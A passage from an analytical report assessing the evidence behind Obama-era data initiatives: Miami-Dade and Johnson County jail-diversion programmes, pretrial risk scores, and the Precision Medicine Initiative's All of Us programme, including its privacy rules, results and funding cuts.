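| Arrests on those calls | 109 | 109 |
| Jail population | over 7,000 to just over 4,700 | 6,979 (2008) to 4,662 (2013) |
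| Saving from closing a jail | nearly $12 million a year | $12 million a year |

Most of this matches. The exception is the cost of the 97 people, which has kept changing, mainly because the first analysis priced a day in jail at $134 and the later ones at $265. Leifman and Coffey give about $16 million and a document from Arizona Courts gives $17 million, for the same days. The source of the White House's $13.7 million is unclear.

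A bigger problem is that the diversion programme, which dates from 2000, came before the analysis. The university chose the 97 people because each had already been referred to the programme at least four times, after separate arrests. They were 5 percent of the people referred but accounted for 22 percent of the referrals, and diversion had repeatedly failed for them. The analysis, which Petrila (2017) calls "quick and dirty" in a set of slides, is good evidence that a few people use a great deal of public money, but it can't show that diversion works.

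The 109 arrests are about one for every 450 crisis calls, which is a very low rate. But nobody knows how many arrests untrained officers would have made on the same calls, and many callers may have needed an ambulance and been unlikely to go to jail anyway.

The fall in the jail population must also have had other causes. Yearly jail bookings dropped by about 44,000 between 2007–08 and 2013–14, while the two police departments in Leifman and Coffey's figures recorded only about 2,100 diversions a year. Each diversion may have prevented more jail time than the average booking involved, because people with mental illness stayed in jail eight times as long as others on the same charge. But the diversions leave most of the drop in bookings unexplained, and there was no comparison county to show what would have happened anyway.

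Patil said on Science Friday that the county spent about a million dollars on crisis training in the first year, saved more than $10 million "in the first year alone" and closed an entire jail. He presented a slow change with several likely causes as a quick return on one investment. Leifman and Coffey give a similar saving of $12 million a year, but theirs comes from closing a jail after the number of inmates had fallen for several years. In 2008, eight years into the programme, the county still held nearly 7,000 people in jail.

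All of this happened before the White House initiative began, so none of it was a result of the initiative. The initiative's supporters could fairly say that Miami-Dade had found a humane way to handle crisis calls, but not that other counties could expect the same savings.

Another founding member, Pinellas County in Florida, had a team of case managers for 31 frequent utilizers. The University of South Florida found that the team reduced costs, according to Florida Trend. A further difficulty with small programmes like this is that they choose people at their worst, and someone who has just spent a very bad year in and out of jail will often have a better one next, with or without help.

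### Testing outreach in Johnson County

Johnson County, in the suburbs of Kansas City, has produced much stronger evidence because researchers there used comparison groups. Its partnership with the University of Chicago began in May 2016, a month before the White House launch, according to Sullivan, the county's director of corrections. The researchers included Rayid Ghani, whose team was also building the risk scores for police officers in Charlotte. Bauman (2017) explained that they used records from the justice system, the ambulance service and the mental health centre to rank the 200 people most at risk of returning to jail within a year. Jin called this one of the initiative's best examples, but said in late 2016 that nobody yet knew whether acting on the list would help.

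Rodolfa and colleagues later tested an improved version on past data. Of the 100 people with the highest scores, 82 were back in jail within a year. The model did only slightly better than simply ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year, which would have found about 73.

The score predicts who is likely to go back to jail, but some of those people may be too ill for a phone call to make any difference. To test whether outreach helped, the county started a randomised trial in 2019. Every month, its mobile crisis team received the names of 100 people at high, medium or low risk, without knowing each person's risk level. The team phoned them and, if that failed, knocked on their doors to offer help. A control group received only the county's usual services.

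Outreach had its clearest effect on people at the highest risk. In the control group, 16 percent used the county's mental health services over the next year, and outreach raised this by 10.8 percentage points. Outreach also lowered the share who went back to jail by 3.7 points, from 51 percent in the control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Arrests fell by 6 points and time in jail fell by about 12 days from an average of 44, but neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard.

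The trial showed that outreach got more people into care, but it did not show that outreach reduced jail bookings. The pandemic made the results harder to interpret because jail bookings fell by about 40 percent and the team had to replace its visits with letters. A larger trial in normal times might have found a real reduction in bookings.

The score was also racially biased. Among people who did return to jail, the model had selected white people for help at a rate 50 percent higher than others. Rodolfa and colleagues found that they could correct this by setting a different cut-off for each group, without making the list less accurate overall. A biased score in this programme causes someone to miss out on help, whereas a biased pretrial score can keep a person in jail.

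There is better evidence that a simpler programme in the same county kept people out of jail. Since November 2016, staff have asked everyone who arrives at the jail eight questions about symptoms and past treatment. In March 2017, the county began phoning residents whose answers suggested a severe mental illness, usually within a day of their release. People from neighbouring counties answered the same questions but got no call. *Reducing the burden of mental illness on the criminal justice system* (Batistich, Evans and Phillips, 2025, *Journal of Urban Economics*) compares the two groups before and after the calls began. The share who returned to jail within 60 days fell by about 8 percentage points more among residents than among people from neighbouring counties. The effect was about as large after a year, but less certain.

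The county reached 45 percent of the people it was meant to contact and connected 27 percent to care. Contact cost about $15 a person, and Results for America's *Brief Jail Mental Health Screen* puts the full cost, including treatment, at about $278 a case. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes for residents in 2017 could explain part of the result. Even so, it suggests that calling people as soon as they leave jail may matter more than a sophisticated score. The calls went to people who had just left jail, while the other programme covered anyone released in the past three years.

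### The dispute over pretrial risk scores

Under cash bail, a judge sets an amount, and a defendant who can't pay it waits in jail. A poor defendant who poses no danger can therefore stay in jail while a richer, more dangerous one goes home. According to the fact sheet reproduced in AISP's *Launching the Data-Driven Justice Initiative*, more than 450,000 people were in jail awaiting trial on any given day, and the White House cited a study of New York's Rikers Island in which over 86 percent of detainees had a bond of $500 or less. Ben McAdams, mayor of Salt Lake County, told Government Technology he saw no reason to hold people who posed no risk and would return to court.

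A risk score is meant to make release before trial depend on a defendant's likely behaviour rather than their money. It typically uses facts such as age, past convictions and missed court dates. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, began using one in 2014. The White House reported that the county's jail population had since fallen by 40 percent with no increase in reported crime. This is another before-and-after comparison, so the tool may have caused only part of the fall.

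Critics argue that the scores carry past bias forward. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, residents will build up longer records for the same behaviour, and the score will count those records as a sign of danger even if the formula leaves out race.

A score can also be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 100 defendants, 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second would be arrested again if released. A tool marks 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk, and in both groups 60 percent of those marked would be arrested again. But among people who would not be arrested again, the tool wrongly marks a third in the first group (20 out of 60) and only a tenth in the second (8 out of 80). No cut-off can remove every such difference unless the predictions are perfect or the groups have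 the same rearrest rate.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had promoted risk scores for years, withdrew its support in February 2020 because it no longer believed the scores could be part of a fair system. The tools remain in use. According to MDRC's *Center for Criminal Justice Research*, more than 38 jurisdictions have adopted the Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation designed.

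Many people on both sides of the debate over risk scores want to end cash bail, but they disagree about what should replace it. The case for scores is stronger if the alternative is a judge who relies on instinct and a bail schedule, and weaker if courts could release most defendants without scoring them.

Patil knew about the danger, and told Science Friday that his team was finding "biased data all over the place". But when FedScoop asked what he had left undone in criminal justice, he named making "the judiciary more data-driven", so that judges could work more efficiently and make decisions with better results. This is slightly surprising, because pretrial scores are tools for judges and every member of the initiative had pledged to work towards them. He may have meant sentencing and other decisions too, or felt that members had made little progress on the pledge.

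### How far it spread, and what followed

The initiative began with 67 governments (seven states and 60 cities and counties). It grew to 120 later in 2016 and about 140 by the end of the year, ranging from Potter County, Pennsylvania, with 16,000 people, to Los Angeles County, with over 10 million.

In December 2016, Patil told FedScoop that the police initiative covered 138 jurisdictions and 94 million people. He seems to have given the totals for the Data-Driven Justice Initiative instead, since they are close to Jin's figures for it of about 140 jurisdictions and 95 million people. A post he had written with Davis and Austin not long before listed 129 police agencies covering 44 million people in the police initiative, and 120 jurisdictions covering 91 million in the justice initiative. Together the two programmes covered just over 94 million people, because about 41 million lived in places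 that belonged to both.

These totals count everyone who lives in a member jurisdiction. When Pennsylvania joined, its whole population was added, even if no county there had linked any records. The totals measure how many governments were interested and don't indicate how many people got help.

In January 2017 the work moved to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, which hired both Overmann and Jin. The move allowed the initiative to continue after the change of president. Arnold Ventures' *Arnold Foundation to Continue Data-Driven Criminal Justice Effort Launched Under Obama Administration* (2017) states that the foundation had already paid for Overmann's White House fellowship. A private foundation with its own pretrial risk tool had therefore funded an official who worked on a programme promoting such tools, although members did not have to choose Arnold's.

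The foundation said that communities were reporting better outcomes and lower costs, but it gave no figures. In 2018 it committed $1.6 million to pilots in Middlesex County, Massachusetts; Long Beach, California; and Johnson County, Iowa, according to the City of Cambridge (2018). Over two years, the three places tested ways for police, mental health staff and social services to share information and work together, according to the National Association of Counties' *Data-Driven Justice Pilot Sites Resources*. The association ran the network of members with the foundation.

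Membership later reached 150 governments, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Moment Has Found Us*. No one appears to have measured how many of them linked their records, or whether their jail populations fell faster than those elsewhere. NACo still offers counties a guide to setting up a diversion system, but its *Data-Driven Justice* describes NACo's related Familiar Faces Initiative in the past tense. Johnson County, Kansas, has extended the work beyond jail by piloting its risk model to find people in danger of overdose or suicide, according to Policy Research Associates.

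## The Precision Medicine Initiative

Obama announced the Precision Medicine Initiative in January 2015. Its centrepiece was a plan for at least a million volunteers to give researchers their DNA, medical records and details of how they live. The initiative could only work if people agreed to take part, whereas counties in the Data-Driven Justice Initiative generally listed people without asking them.

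Precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient, already helps some people with inherited diseases. William Elder, one of the patients in the White House's *The Precision Medicine Initiative*, has a form of cystic fibrosis that responds to Kalydeco. The drug treats the underlying cause of the disease, but only in people with particular mutations, so a doctor has to know the patient's genes before prescribing it. Elder was already taking it in 2013, so his treatment was not a result of the initiative. Patil told Science Friday that some people with cancer and other chronic diseases could already get tailored treatment, and that the problem was extending it to everyone.

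The initiative needed a very large group of volunteers because many important genetic variants are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 carries a variant that raises the risk of a disease from 5 percent to 15 percent. A study of 10,000 people would include about one carrier, who might or might not fall ill. A study of a million would include about 100, and about 15 would get the disease instead of the usual 5, a difference large enough to notice. The group also had to be diverse. A variant that is common in one population can be rare in another, so a test developed mostly on people of European descent may work badly for everyone else.

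### The launch and Patil's part

Obama asked Congress for $215 million for the 2016 budget year. Of this, $130 million was for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to recruit the volunteers, $70 million for the National Cancer Institute to study cancer genetics, and $10 million for the Food and Drug Administration to work on databases and ways to evaluate genetic sequencing, according to BioCentury's *Obama seeks $215M for Precision Medicine Initiative*. The remaining $5 million was for privacy work at the federal office for health information technology, the Jackson Laboratory reported. In December 2015 Congress granted more than $200 million. A year later the 21st Century Cures Act added about $1.5 billion over ten years.

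NIH ran the volunteer programme, which it later named All of Us. In February 2016, NIH made the first awards, including one to Vanderbilt University, which was working with Google's sister company Verily (White House, *Obama Administration Announces Key Actions to Accelerate Precision Medicine Initiative*, 2016). Six makers of electronic health records agreed to test ways for patients to send their own records to researchers. The Department of Veterans Affairs had already enrolled more than 450,000 veterans in a similar programme, and the Department of Defense helped open it to serving personnel. All of Us opened nationally in 2018.

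Obama launched the Precision Medicine Initiative on 30 January 2015, before the White House announced Patil's appointment on 18 February. *Obama Announces $215m Precision Medicine Investment for NIH, FDA* (Proffitt, 2015) reported that Jo Handelsman, OSTP's associate director for science, was already explaining the plan on 29 January. Patil therefore can't have "established" the initiative, as a biographical note with Kampfe's interview says he did. In a 2017 essay for Quartz, Patil wrote that he was "fortunate to help lead" it.

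Patil's recorded work on the initiative was mostly about privacy. He called the initiative his top priority in Scientific American's *First White House Data Chief Discusses His Top Priorities*, which predicted that he would help work out how patients and researchers could share data without giving up privacy. He and Handelsman signed the White House's *Building Trust and Protecting Privacy* (2015), which announced the initiative's privacy principles. He was less involved in announcing the security rules that followed. Sylvia Burwell, the health secretary, and Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, wrote the post announcing those rules, according to FedScoop's *White House releases precision medicine data security framework*.

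### The rules for volunteers' data

Of the four programmes, this one had the most detailed account of what using data "responsibly" required. In March 2015 the White House set up a working group, which OSTP led jointly with NIH and the health department's Office for Civil Rights. The group held round tables with experts, studied the privacy policies of existing biobanks (collections of biological samples for research) and published a draft in July. The draft received more than 100 comments, including many requests for stronger data security. The White House published the final version, *Precision Medicine Initiative* (2015), that November.

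Under these Privacy and Trust Principles, consent is a continuing process. Volunteers can withdraw at any time and for any reason, though they can't remove their data from studies already under way or from combined statistics. They should be able to see the medical information they have contributed, in a form they can understand, and to report mistakes in it. Researchers should publish a summary of their findings whatever the outcome. Nobody may sell the data, use them for targeted advertising, or try to identify a volunteer without authorisation.

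Most of the principles use the word "should", and they gave volunteers no way to enforce them. The working group promised only that measures to keep the data out of court cases "should be explored". The Cures Act went further by requiring NIH to issue certificates of confidentiality, which generally stop researchers from handing over identifiable data in legal proceedings without the volunteer's consent. Josh Denny, the chief executive of All of Us, lists these certificates among the programme's current protections in *Advancing Cross-NIH Science Through Shared Genomic and Real-World Data Infrastructure* (2026).

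The principles also called for volunteers to have a real part in running the programme. Patil told Science Friday that this was a dramatic change because researchers had rarely had the participants themselves "at the table", and that having an advocacy group speak for them was not the same. Denny's list of the 18 members of the programme's advisory panel in 2026 includes three participant ambassadors. Participants are therefore directly represented, but the other members, mostly doctors and scientists, outnumber them.

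The White House then published the security rules in May 2016 as *Precision Medicine Initiative* (2016). They cover five tasks taken from a federal cybersecurity standard: identifying risks, protecting data, detecting intrusions, responding to them and recovering. In practice this meant encryption, logins that required more than a password, records of who had looked at what, and regular checks by outsiders. Patil also favoured paying friendly hackers to look for weaknesses, as the Pentagon had begun to do. Federal agencies in the initiative committed to the framework, and other organisations could adapt it. Under one principle, which is close to Patil's own thinking, organisations should not use security as a reason to deny people their own data or to limit appropriate research.

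In April 2016 he cited the two documents to GBH as proof that "we practice what we preach". The claim is fairer for the Precision Medicine Initiative than for the Police Data Initiative, which let each department decide how to protect the people in its files.

### Why removing names is not enough

The security framework warned organisations not to rely on de-identification alone, because no method guarantees anonymity. Anonymity is especially hard to guarantee for DNA, because even without a name attached, a genome is unique to one person or a pair of identical twins.

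*Your DNA Kit Feeds a Surveillance Database* (Jackson, 2026) reports that scientists have found that as few as 30 markers, or points where people's DNA differs, can single out one person. As a rough calculation, if each marker comes in two equally common versions, two unrelated people will match at any one marker about 37.5 percent of the time. If the markers are independent, the chance of matching at all 30 is 0.375 to the 30th power, or about one in 6 trillion, in a world of about 8 billion people.

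Identifying the person a genome came from requires another sample for comparison, but that sample can come from a relative. Jackson cites research from 2018 in which a database covering 2 percent of a population contained a third cousin or closer relative of almost anyone in that population. A searcher can build a family tree from such a match and use age and place to narrow down the candidates.

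All of Us therefore requires researchers to register, take training and sign a legal agreement. They analyse the data on the programme's own platform, which monitors their work and does not let them download the raw data. In one tier of the data, the programme also shifts the dates in medical records while keeping events in order. These controls make misuse harder, but the genomes are still not anonymous.

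They also can't solve a problem that Patil raised with Kampfe. If two parents give their DNA, he said, "effectively that child's DNA is given up as well". This is an exaggeration, since a child inherits half of each parent's DNA and the parents' genomes don't show which half. But they can still reveal a lot about the child. If both parents carry one copy of a variant that causes disease only in people with two, each child has a one in four chance of having the disease. If one parent has two copies, every child will carry at least one. The child hasn't agreed to share this information and has no right to withdraw the parents' data.

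Relatives can benefit too. Denny describes a man in his sixties, with no relevant family history, who learned through All of Us that he had a variant linked to thyroid cancer. Doctors found an early tumour and removed his thyroid. His sibling has the same variant and is now monitored regularly.

### When keeping data locked up does harm

Patil's argument that locking data up can be a form of abuse is most convincing for rare diseases. If a few dozen people have a condition and no hospital shares its records, no researcher may ever see enough cases to find the cause. He complained to Kampfe that many doctors and hospitals regard medical records as their property, even though patients suffer if the data leak.

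Joseph Fins, a medical ethicist at Weill Cornell, said in the Los Angeles Times' *DNA database could help predict your disease — then get you fired* (2016) that precision medicine might be good for society and still harm individuals. He also said technology was outpacing the privacy laws.

Privacy is a weaker objection than it seems in Patil's example, because the family want their sick child's data opened and a hospital that refuses is overriding their wishes. The harder problems are that the child may be too young to agree and may object later, and that a rare disease makes a patient easier to recognise. These are good reasons to give the records to vetted researchers instead of publishing them, but weak reasons to withhold them entirely. Controlled access can also be quick. Denny says a new researcher can start work on All of Us data in under two hours, compared with 9 to 12 months for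 other large studies.

### Insurance and the fear of taking part

In 2017 Patil warned that the Republican health bill, the American Health Care Act, would frighten people away from giving their data. He wrote in the Quartz essay that a key concern among people his colleagues met around the country was whether the data could be used against them or their families. The bill would weaken protection for people with pre-existing conditions, and "at the genetic level, every one of us has a preexisting condition".

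He was partly wrong about the law. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 already barred health insurers from using genetic information to refuse coverage or set prices, and barred employers from using it to hire or fire. The House bill would not have repealed it. But that act does not protect people once they become ill, whereas the Affordable Care Act does so for health insurance. Under the bill, a volunteer who learned of a genetic risk would therefore have been protected while healthy, but in some states could have been charged more once the disease appeared if their insurance had lapsed.

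The Senate failed to pass a repeal that July, so nobody found out whether volunteers would have stayed away. The comments Patil heard at the meetings are good evidence that people were worried, but they don't show how many would have refused to take part.

The 2008 act also does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, or employers with fewer than 15 staff. In 2017 Patil called for "an aggressive update", and two years later he told Kampfe that the act was "kind of outdated" because Congress had not foreseen so many tests with such specific results.

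Newer tests support his view. Blood tests can now detect proteins typical of Alzheimer's disease, which a law about genes generally doesn't cover. In Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026), the bioethicist Emily Largent discusses the resulting gaps. Illinois has extended its genetic privacy law to such tests, effective January 2027, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's*. All of Us has also begun to measure proteins, so far in nearly 10,000 people.

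### What All of Us has produced

The programme has built a very large research database but will almost certainly miss its targets for volunteers. The goals below are for the end of 2026 and come from Denny's presentation. The results come from a June 2026 announcement (NIH, 2026) and NIH's slightly later *Funding and Research Partnerships*.

| Goal for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|
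| 1 million volunteers who have given all the basic data | 888,000 enrolled, not all with full data |
| Whole genomes from 1 million people | 535,000 |
| 10,000 researchers using the data | over 25,000 |

Researchers can use data from 747,000 people in the database, and nearly 482,000 health records are linked to genomes. NIH calls it the largest database in the world to combine the two.

NIH also says that 86 percent of participants come from groups historically underrepresented in medical research. These groups include women and older adults, who make up well over half of the adult population, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. In a February 2024 paper in *Nature*, the programme's researchers reported a narrower figure: 46 percent of participants with sequenced genomes belonged to racial and ethnic minorities. Even by that measure, the programme is far more diverse than most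 genetic studies.

The same paper drew criticism for a chart of participants' genomes coloured by race and ethnicity. The chart was made with UMAP, a method that plots complex data in two dimensions. UMAP keeps similar genomes together but can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. Several geneticists objected that the chart made races look like separate biological groups, when human genetic variation is mostly gradual.

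Researchers have published more than 1,600 papers with the data. One of the latest, *Frequency of pharmacogenomic variation and medication exposures* (Haddad et al., 2026), looked at 16 genes that affect how people respond to drugs. All of the nearly 100,000 participants had a variant in at least one of these genes. A variant only matters to someone who takes a drug it affects, so this doesn't mean that everyone needs different prescriptions.

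Much less has reached patients. Broad Clinical Labs and Mass General Brigham have used the data to develop a clinical test for inherited risk of eight heart and circulatory conditions. A low-cost model for predicting prostate cancer risk is in a trial with 5,000 veterans. Researchers have also identified existing drugs that may help prevent Alzheimer's disease, but these are not yet treatments for it. NIH's list of achievements does not include a new drug in use.

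The clearest benefit so far has gone to the volunteers. The programme has returned DNA results to more than 277,000 of them. About 5,490, or 2 percent, learned of a variant that could threaten their lives, and over 145,000 learned of one that could affect how their bodies process medicines. One participant found out about a mutation linked to a dangerous heart rhythm and now takes a beta blocker. Doctors already knew about the mutation and had the drug, so the benefit came from genetic screening rather than a new discovery from the database. The totals count people who received results, and don't show how many got treatment or lived longer because of it.

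### Cost and cuts

Some critics doubted from the start that this was the best use of the money. Ronald Bayer and Sandro Galea, two public health scholars, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that enthusiasm for precision medicine could distract from poverty and other social causes of ill health. All of Us answers part of the objection by collecting data on people's circumstances as well as their genes, but collecting this data doesn't itself reduce poverty. Supporters can point out that other scientists, including those at small universities, now get the data free, although they still have to pay for computing time to run large analyses.

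The budget has since fallen sharply. All of Us received $357 million in 2024, $184 million less than the year before, according to Healthcare Innovation's *All of Us Research Program Funding Drops 34 Percent* (2024). NIH projects $122 million for 2027, nearly 80 percent below 2023. Congress had built most of this fall into the Cures Act, which set its yearly amounts in advance at $419 million for 2023, $235 million for 2024, $31 million for 2026 and nothing after that. The cuts therefore began before the second Trump administration, and they deepened because Congress did not replace the money. In June 2026 a coalition of research, medical and participant groups asked for extra funds in *Dedicated FY 2027 funding for the All of Us Research Program* (2026).

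Other parts of NIH and two other federal agencies contributed about $106 million in 2026, mostly for their own studies using the volunteers. NIH says this does not make up for the cuts, which have slowed enrolment, reduced data collection and delayed the plan to recruit large numbers of children. For 2026, the programme aimed to keep more than 300,000 people actively involved, about a third of those enrolled. The rest have still given useful data, but researchers will learn less about how their health changes as they age.
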